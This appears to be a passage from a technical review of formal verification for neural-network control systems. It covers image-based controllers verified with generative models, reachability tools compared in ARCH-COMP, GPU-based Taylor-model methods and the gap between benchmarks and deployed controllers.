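*Bridging Dimensions* replaces the image controller with surrogate models. Another approach keeps the controller and replaces the camera. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained a generator to produce the camera image from the aircraft's state and connected it to the controller.

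### From position to steering angle

The aircraft's state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, which software reduces to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network estimates p and θ from these 128 pixel values. The steering angle φ is −0.74 times the estimate of p minus 0.44 times the estimate of θ.

The picture also depends on things outside the state, such as the position of the centre-line dashes, which shift as the aircraft moves along the runway. The generator therefore takes two more inputs, called latent variables, which select one of the possible pictures for a given state.

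Katz and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. During training, a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real, while the second network learns to tell them from real ones. Both networks also receive the state, so the generated picture has to match it. Most verification tools could not handle the resulting generator, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to reproduce its pictures. Connecting this network to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

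For the analysis, they divided the state space into 128 × 128 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47°. For every cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values. The limits of the next state follow from the plant's equations:

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ,  θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here p′ and θ′ are the values after a time step Δt, v is the speed of 5 m/s, and L is the distance of 5 m between the front and back wheels. Sine and tangent increase over the relevant range, so inserting the largest values on the right side of the equations gives the largest values on the left. The program marks every cell that the resulting box touches as reachable and continues from these whole cells.

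The number of cells is finite, so the set of reachable cells may stop changing, and the result then holds for all later times. The set settled near the centre line after 16 s from any starting position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. Katz and colleagues also proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error.

### One-step and multi-step error

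*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses this method as its baseline and divides the method's over-approximation into two parts. The one-step error arises within a control step, because the method bounds the action separately from the state and puts a box around the result. The multi-step error arises between control steps, when the program expands the box to whole cells or snaps it to the grid.

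The taxiing equations show the size of both. Suppose the network estimates p and θ exactly. The controller updates φ once per second, so for small angles the heading after one control step is about

θ + φ = 0.56θ − 0.74p

with angles in degrees and p in metres. Over one cell, this expression varies by 0.39°. The baseline adds the full range of φ, 0.33°, to the full range of θ, 0.47°, and gets 0.80°. That is the one-step error. A range of 0.80° touches two or three rows of cells, so snapping widens it to 0.94° or 1.41°.

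Cai and colleagues reduce the one-step error by composition, which means analysing the generator, controller and plant as one function. The simplest way is to add the plant's equations to the network as a last layer and bound the next state directly with a tool such as α,β-CROWN. This failed for the aircraft because the tool's first rough bound on φ went beyond 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They therefore used nnenum, which computes the exact output set of a ReLU network as a union of star sets and keeps the link between state and action. They replaced the plant's equations with linear ones plus an error interval.

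To reduce the multi-step error, they unroll the loop, so that the program snaps to the grid only after every second or third control step. Each additional step adds another copy of the generator with its own latent variables, so two steps of the taxiing loop have six inputs. The program also has to compute the sets for the steps in between, or it could miss a violation there.

| Reachable cells | Baseline | Composition, 1 step | Composition, 2 steps |
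|---|---|---|---|
| From a single cell, after two control steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| From the full initial set, at convergence | 661 | 383 | 240 |

At convergence, the baseline's set is 2.75 times as large as the two-step method's. When Cai and colleagues made the problem harder by doubling the width of the cells in both directions, only the two-step method's set was tight enough to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less well-trained controller, both new methods proved this and the baseline did not. The one-step and two-step methods took far more computation than the baseline, at 51 and 3,955 hours respectively, summed over all machines.

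### Why a nearly stationary car seems to hit the obstacle

The second test system is a car that has to stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance to that vehicle (0 to 60 m) and the car's speed (0 to 30 m/s), divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The controller reads a 32 × 32 grey image 20 times per second. The generator computes this image from the distance and four latent variables.

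Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found collisions in 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. They then tried to prove the others safe. The plant is linear, so they could add it to the network as a last layer and use α,β-CROWN. They proved no cells safe with one step between snaps, 384 with two steps and 2,669 with three, which left 3,868 undecided.

The one-step method failed even for a car almost 60 m away that was barely moving. In the bottom row of the grid, the speed is at most 0.3 m/s, so the car moves at most 0.015 m in each 0.05 s step. Each cell is 0.6 m long, but a car at the near edge of its cell still crosses into the next one, and snapping adds that whole cell to the set. The set therefore advances 0.6 m per step, 40 times as fast as the car, and reaches the obstacle after about 100 steps, or 5 s.

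Snapping also cancels the effect of the brakes. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the constants of the car model, in which the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s² even when the braking command is zero. A car at 0.3 m/s therefore slows to 0.17 m/s after one step and has stopped after three. But 0.17 m/s is still in the bottom row, so snapping resets the upper limit to 0.3 m/s every time. If the program unrolls three steps, every car in this row has stopped before the first snap.

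### A slower controller is easier to verify

Cai and colleagues then lowered the control rate. With three steps between snaps, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 per cent at 20 Hz to 7.4 per cent at 10 Hz and 3.5 per cent at 5 Hz. The controller performed slightly worse at the lower rates because it reacted later, and the number of cells with simulated collisions rose from 3,463 to 3,521 and 3,617.

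Arranging their results by the time between snaps shows how much depends on it. The entries are the numbers of cells proved safe:

| Time between snaps | 20 Hz | 10 Hz | 5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0 | | |
| 0.10 s | 384 | 390 | |
| 0.15 s | 2,669 | | |
| 0.20 s | | 2,892 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | | 5,739 | |
| 0.40 s | | | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | | | 6,035 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 Hz, but its main text agrees with this table.) Unrolling two steps at 20 Hz proves almost the same number of cells as one step at 10 Hz. The lower rate helps because the program snaps fewer times per second. The proof covers only the slower controller, so an engineer relying on it has to run the car at that rate.

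A larger controller and generator that use attention layers and process colour images gave similar results at 10 Hz. With three steps, 7.8 per cent of the cells remained undecided, but the computation took 3,609 hours, compared with 374 for the smaller networks.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found the same effect with the taxiing aircraft. The share of cells from which they could show that it stays on the runway fell from 90 per cent at 1 Hz to 76 per cent at 10 Hz and to zero at 100 Hz. They then analysed a controller that reacts continuously, so that the time between snaps no longer depends on a control rate. For each cell, their method has three steps:

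1. Simulate sample trajectories from the cell for a short time, and draw a somewhat larger region around their start and end points.
2. Fit a linear function to the joined network on this region, and record how far the network deviates from it in either direction.
3. Let CORA compute the states that the aircraft can reach if the linear function, plus or minus these deviations, steers it. If they leave the region, enlarge it and start again.

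The linear function is a surrogate for the generator and controller, and the recorded deviations are the gap between the surrogate and what it replaces. With this method, 84 per cent of the cells passed.

These verdicts are not yet proofs, because the gap must be shown to hold at every state in the region. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm it with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but the tools ran out of time or crashed on about 80 per cent of the cells. Most of the other gaps held, but a few were too small by about 5 per cent. They then widened all the gaps by 10 per cent, which lowered the share of cells to 83 per cent, but the tools still could not check most of them. The result is also limited to a controller with no delay between readings, whereas a real one takes readings at a finite and slightly irregular rate.

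### All 10,000 cells decided

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues returned to the braking car with the same generator and the 20 Hz controller, and decided every cell. Their tool follows the box from each cell, or from smaller pieces of it, without snapping it to the grid. It tries several methods in turn:

| Method | Cells decided |
|---|---|
| Sampling, which found a collision | 3,464 |
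| Forward analysis | 2,208 |
| Forward analysis with optimised bounds and splitting | 551 |
| Unrolling | 3 |
| Forward analysis completed by backward analysis from the collision states | 3,774 |

Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided, 3,867 turned out to be safe, so almost all of the undecided area was due to the analysis rather than unsafe behavior. Deciding all 3,868 cells took about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours of GPU time.

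Unrolling had produced all the proofs in the earlier study, but here it settled only three cells. Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why. One possible reason is that unrolling helped earlier mainly by avoiding snaps, and their tool does not snap. Unrolling also ran only on cells the forward methods had failed to decide.

The computation used 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds account for rounding errors in the software library. A strict proof would also have to account for these errors.

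### Which pictures the proof covers

A "safe" verdict means the car avoids a collision from every state in the cell and for every sequence of pictures the generator can produce within the chosen latent ranges. The latent values may change at every control step, so the proof covers sequences in which the scene changes 20 times per second. It does not cover pictures the generator cannot produce, and none of these studies proves a limit on how much real pictures can differ from generated ones.

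Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they defend the method because it goes beyond simulation and testing. For the braking car, it mostly added certainty. The complete analysis reclassified only one of the 6,537 cells in which their simulations had found no collision, and further sampling was enough to find that one. However, the simulations alone could not have established that the other cells were classified correctly.

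Narrow latent ranges can greatly limit what the proof covers. For the braking car, Cai and colleagues restricted each of the four latent variables to between −0.01 and 0.01. According to their appendix, these variables follow a standard normal distribution, so only about four in a billion random draws have all four values in this range. The proof therefore covers very little of the variation that the generator is meant to represent.

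For the aircraft, Katz and colleagues trained the generator with latent values between −1 and 1 but verified only those between −0.8 and 0.8, which make up 64 per cent of the draws, because the generator often produced pictures with artefacts near the edges of the full range. Excluding such pictures is reasonable if the real camera never produces anything similar, but it also shows that the analyst decides which pictures the verification covers.

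Even with the full range, the generator will almost never reproduce a real picture exactly. It has four inputs, so its pictures form a surface of at most four dimensions in the 128-dimensional space of all pictures. Katz and colleagues therefore use a verification tool to find the nearest picture to each training picture that the generator can produce for the same state, and measure the distance between the two. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from white to black. Using this measure, they found and discarded a generator that left out large parts of the centre line. But the measure covers only the pictures in the sample, which all came from a flight simulator.

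Akinwande and colleagues compared generated pictures with frames from simulators. The root mean square error per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), was 0.04 for the aircraft's generator and 0.19 for the braking car's. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.85 and 0.45 respectively. The braking generator got the average brightness right but lost the structure of the scene, and the most complete proof for an image controller so far relies on it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the braking generator's training pictures are unpublished and may have shown different scenes, whereas the aircraft's generator learned from a network whose training data included the test frames.

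### Better generators

Akinwande and colleagues propose a generator whose latent variables have a physical meaning. For a colour version of the braking car, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. The network learns directly from pairs of simulated pictures and conditions, without an adversarial discriminator. It has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million in the earlier colour generator, and its structural similarity is 0.82, compared with 0.49 for the earlier one. Part of this improvement in similarity may come from the test, which gave the new generator each frame's true sun altitude but fixed the old one's latent variables at the middle of their range.

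With this generator, the tool proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the remaining 1,825. The user can state that the proof covers every altitude of the sun, as the generator depicts it. The old generator was too large to verify on the same hardware. The result holds for a convolutional perception network, not for the benchmark's original network, which has attention layers and takes much longer to verify.

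In *Action-Guided Reachability*, Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables altogether, so each state has exactly one picture. They argue that when latent variables have no physical meaning, the analyst has to choose wide ranges for them, which include many pictures the camera never takes. On four systems, the computed range of the safety margin was between 1.9 and 69 times as wide with a cGAN as with their generator. But a single picture per state cannot represent changes in light or weather, so the proof does not cover them.

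Their training also accounts for how the controller uses the picture. One part of the objective penalises errors in the pixels that most influence the action, and another penalises differences between the actions for the real and generated pictures. On the mountain car, adding the second penalty reduced the average distance between the two closed loops from 3.05 to 0.07 per cent of the state range, although the pictures became slightly less accurate. Pixel error is therefore a poor guide to how well a generator works in a closed loop. But on their own braking system, the distance was still 4.45 per cent, not much less than the 5.26 per cent with a cGAN. These distances are averages over 20 initial states, not upper bounds.

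### What a bound on the gap would require

For a proof to carry over to the camera, the generator does not have to reproduce every picture. It is enough if, for every state x in the enclosure and every picture that the camera can take there, some latent value z within the chosen range satisfies

|π(camera picture) − π(G(x, z))| ≤ ε

where G is the generator and π the image controller. The tool can then inflate the control action by ε at every step, as with any other surrogate. Pixel distances help only in combination with a Lipschitz constant of the controller, which can be large for an image network.

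Checking this condition for every possible image would require a description of the camera. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) avoids learned generators for simple scenes. The method divides a scene into objects, computes how each one moves in the image as the state changes, and recombines them, which gives guaranteed bounds on every pixel. It was tested on three standard simulated control tasks, including the cart-pole and the pendulum. Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes, where nobody can list everything that affects the image.

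The other option is to estimate ε from recorded images. Geng and colleagues bound the error of a perception network this way, using state-dependent conformal bounds and no generator. The same kind of sampling could provide an ε for a generator, but that guarantee would be statistical too, and it would apply only to the conditions under which the images were recorded.

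## What comparisons of tools show about tightness and time

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a new tool and test it on problems their authors chose. ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition behind the cruise-control and docking benchmarks, runs every tool on the same problems and computer. Its category for neural network controllers has run since 2019. Sasaki and colleagues write that its purpose is to show what current tools can do, not to rank them.

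### The 2026 competition

Four tools entered in 2026. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, and splits the initial set when necessary. immrax encloses the states in boxes or polytopes. In 2023, three tools attempted ten benchmarks, according to the *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*.

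The 12 benchmarks of 2026 contain 23 problems, because some have several controllers or initial sets. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables. A tool solves a problem if it proves the property or finds a run that violates it. CROWN-Reach solved 21 of the 23, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. immrax gave results for six, but with controllers that react continuously.

Eight of the 23 problems concern a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools assume that the pilot always chooses the middle value or always the worst one.

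The table gives the times for a selection of the other problems:

| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
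| Navigation, robust | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | unknown | no entry | unknown |

No tool is best on every benchmark. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach proved the property only for an initial set a hundredth as wide. But on one of the two double-pendulum controllers, CORA returned "unknown", while CROWN-Reach proved the property in 67 seconds with 225 pieces and JuliaReach did so in 825 seconds with 72.

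The two navigation problems differ only in how the controller was trained. The standard controller was trained on single states, and the robust controller was trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller 181 times as fast as the standard one. This ratio is larger than the ratio between any two tools' times on the same problem in the table. CROWN-Reach verified the robust controller only six times as fast as the standard one, so the benefit also depends on the tool.

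### Two unsolved benchmarks

No tool has fully solved the docking or cart-pole benchmark. CORA and CROWN-Reach returned their "unknown" verdicts within 95 seconds, so their enclosures were too loose. More time would help only if the tools used it for something like further splitting.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The narrow margin between the initial speeds and that limit may matter at least as much. JuliaReach proved the property after its developers halved the range of initial velocities, which widened the margin but left the speed limit just as nonlinear. In the worst corner of the initial set, the margin rose from less than 2 per cent of the limit to about 51 per cent.

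The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 control steps. The cart's position and the pole's angle may both start as far as 0.1 from zero, but must be within 0.001 of it from 8 s onwards. If the loop shrank distances by 2 per cent per step, the error recurrence implies that a tool could add a surplus of no more than about 0.00002 at each step to meet this requirement.

CORA's proof for the smaller initial set covers 2.6 per cent of the original volume and took 227 seconds. Covering the whole set would take 81 pieces of that size, or about five hours at the same speed. This would succeed only if the outer pieces are no harder to verify than the central one.

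### Seven tools in 2023

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, compared their tool with six others on 29 problems. They adjusted each tool's settings for each problem, aiming for reachable sets of similar size, and then compared how long the tools took. They built one of the six themselves by combining α,β-CROWN, which bounds the network, with Flow*, a Taylor-model solver that handles the plant.

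The second column counts the problems each tool solved out of those it was run on. The other columns give the times for the four largest plants:

| Tool | Solved | Cruise control | Docking | Attitude | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 of 29 | 2.8 s | 46 s | 8.6 s | 529 s |
| CORA | 25 of 28 | 3.7 s | 34 s | 1.9 s | unsound |
| JuliaReach | 18 of 28 | unknown | 37 s | 20 s | unknown |
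| Verisig 2.0 | 13 of 17 | 1,980 s | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| RINO | 12 of 17 | 10 s | crashed | 121 s | crashed |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 2 of 29 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | 0 of 29 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The docking problem was easier than the competition's version. The spacecraft started in a square 2 wide instead of 36, with a fixed velocity, and the controller had two layers of 64 neurons instead of 256.

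On the quadrotor, some simulated trajectories left the sets that CORA had computed, so those sets did not contain every reachable state. CORA's sets and simulations also disagreed with those of the other tools on a smaller plant, which accounts for three of the 25 problems CORA solved. In 2026, CORA verified a quadrotor with the same number of state variables and neurons in 33 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues mention no such discrepancy.

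Verisig 2.0 failed on three of the four largest plants, although it uses Taylor models as POLAR-Express does.

### What changed after 2023

One TORA problem appears in both comparisons, with the same initial set, goal and number of steps, and with a sigmoid controller of the same size:

| Tool | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 2.7 s | 4.7 s |
| JuliaReach | 19.5 s | 0.15 s |
| CROWN with Flow* | unknown after 218 s | 7.1 s |
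| POLAR-Express | 0.5 s | did not enter |

The last change in CROWN's results came with a different way of connecting it to Flow*. In 2023, Wang and colleagues passed only a range of control actions to Flow*. CROWN-Reach uses the same two programs but passes linear bounds that preserve much of the link between state and action. Its developers mention no splitting on this problem. Settings and hardware also differed, but the result supports the view that dependency loss, more than poor bounds on the network, caused the earlier failures.

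JuliaReach's improvement is harder to interpret. By default, it reports the time of a second run, after a first run has warmed up the program. Wang and colleagues counted the first run, in which memory allocation took the largest share of the time. Counting that run is why JuliaReach took between 17 and 20 seconds on almost every small problem.

Since then, the competition reports have mostly recorded gains in speed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) mentions speed-ups of up to tenfold, including those of JuliaReach and NNV on TORA. Between 2025 and 2026, the returning tools solved essentially the same problems. JuliaReach became two to four times as fast on several of them after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, and its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 minutes. POLAR-Express did not take part in 2026, so its lead over the other tools may no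 longer hold.

### Taylor models on a graphics processor

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, May 2026) presented DiffReach, which combines CROWN with Taylor models on a graphics processor. A Taylor model can have very many terms if the plant has many state variables, and the number of terms varies during the computation, which slows down graphics processors. DiffReach keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, products of time with the other variables. The size of this description stays fixed during the computation and grows with the square of the number of state variables.

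DiffReach also requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the network's output is still a linear Taylor model, which the tool can use directly in the next step. Shen and Chou say that earlier tools of this kind, including CROWN-Reach, typically convert the Taylor model into an interval before applying CROWN, and so lose some of the links between state variables.

They compared DiffReach with two other tools, using 128 random initial sets and a horizon of 10:

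- In discrete time, with a randomly initialised network as the plant, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN, and its sets had a similar volume. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because it bounds all the steps jointly.
- In continuous time, with a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but its sets were much larger. Up to 95 per cent of its results had infinite volume because the numbers overflowed.

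The largest test had 72 state variables and modelled six quadrotors that pull each other towards the centre of the group. DiffReach computed 100 steps in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. Its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the range of 100,000 simulations. The true excess is probably smaller, because simulations seldom reach the edges of the reachable set.

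The sets were looser for a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. The enclosure of the hand's position was 1.75 times as wide as the simulated range in one direction and 1.96 times in the other. With 512 pieces the ratios fell to 1.53 and 1.44, and the time rose from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds.

The error still grows with the horizon. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, Shen and Chou divided the volume of each enclosure by that of the simulated range. The median ratio was 1.9 at the original horizon and 18.6 at five times that horizon. These figures exclude the 42 per cent of runs that ended in an infinite volume. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the median ratio at the longer horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite results to 24 per cent.

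### The methods side by side

The table also includes methods from earlier sections:

| Method family | What it keeps between steps | What drives its cost | Largest case reported | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | two limits per coordinate | number of pieces | 270 state variables (Everett and colleagues) | the box becomes too large or infinite |
| Taylor models with polynomial surrogates | a polynomial in the initial state and a remainder | number of terms | 12 state variables, 192 neurons, 50 steps (Wang and colleagues) | the remainder outgrows the polynomial |
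| Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes | coefficients shared between coordinates | number of generators | 12 state variables, 192 neurons, 50 steps (Sasaki and colleagues) | order reduction and neuron errors widen the set |
| CROWN with Taylor models | mainly linear terms and an interval | number of pieces | 72 state variables, 100 steps (Shen and Chou) | the interval overflows on long horizons |
| Exact sets over several steps | every piece of the set | number of unstable ReLUs | 12 neurons in plant and controller, 5 steps (Zhang and Xu) | the number of pieces becomes too large |
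| Unrolling | the equations of several steps | unstable ReLUs times steps | 300 neurons, 5 steps at a time (Sidrane and colleagues) | the solver runs out of time |
| Smaller controller with a proven gap | the small controller's set, widened by the gap | computing the gap | 100 neurons replaced by 10, 300 steps (Xiang and Shao) | the gap uses up the safety margin |
| State-based stand-in with a sampled gap | the stand-in's set, widened by the gap | number of regions and runs | 4,097 inputs, 60 steps (Geng and colleagues) | a "safe" verdict may be wrong for some starts |
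| Image generator | a set of states, without the image | size of the generator, number of cells | 10,000 cells, 1,043 GPU hours (Akinwande and colleagues) | the camera produces images outside the proof |

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The competition measures tightness only indirectly. Sasaki and colleagues report verdicts, times and plots, but no set sizes, so an enclosure barely tight enough for a proof counts as much as a far tighter one. Other studies use different measures, such as the volume of the enclosure and the widest initial set for which a proof succeeds, both used by Xie and Alanwar.

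A volume ratio can look much worse than a width ratio because volume multiplies the excess width across dimensions. DiffReach's volume ratio of 18.6, spread evenly over the 12 state variables of a quadrotor, means only 28 per cent more width in each. Its width ratio of 1.37, if it applied to each of the 18 position coordinates of the six quadrotors, would make the enclosure's volume in those coordinates about 290 times too large.

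The results also depend on who chooses the settings. In the competition, developers tune their own tools. For instance, JuliaReach's team divided the initial set into 240 boxes for one TORA controller and into 12 boxes of unequal size for the pendulum. The published times cover only the final run, not the search for good settings. Wang and colleagues tuned the other groups' tools and may have missed better settings.

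Hardware can favour one method over another. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use a graphics processor to analyse many pieces in parallel, but the specification of the competition's server lists only a 64-core processor and no graphics processor. Shen and Chou used a powerful graphics card, while Wang and colleagues used a six-core computer with 16 GB of memory. Parallel computation can also slow a tool on small problems. With 12 threads, POLAR-Express's time for the quadrotor fell from 1,007 to 529 seconds, but its time for TORA with a ReLU controller rose from 0.10 to 0.25 seconds.

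Even the verdicts may refer to different systems. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the single-pendulum property, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct, because the controller in immrax's version reacts continuously and, from one corner of the initial set, brings the pendulum into range too late. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as "falsified" in a table but describe it as verified in the text.

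Comparing two versions of the same tool, as Xie and Alanwar did with Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials, avoids many of these problems. They also recorded their predictions before running the experiments. Such a comparison gives a clear answer about one component, but it doesn't show which complete tool would work best on a new problem.

### How far the benchmarks are from deployed controllers

The competition's controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The cruise controller has about 1,800 parameters (weights and constants), the quadrotor controller about 9,300 and the docking controller about 68,000. The motion planners that Nath and colleagues studied often have millions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards general-purpose models for robots that work alongside people,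 and argues that the models' complexity makes them both useful and hard to trust.

Network size is only part of the difficulty. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, and suggest that some benchmarks may be so hard because the network and plant interact repeatedly. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces of a set at once. But a verifier that bounds a large network quickly still has to pass a tight set to the next control step.

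The competition kept the same 12 benchmarks in 2026 because several remain open. Stable benchmarks make progress easier to track but also let developers tune their tools to known problems. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks, more complex plants or more demanding specifications.
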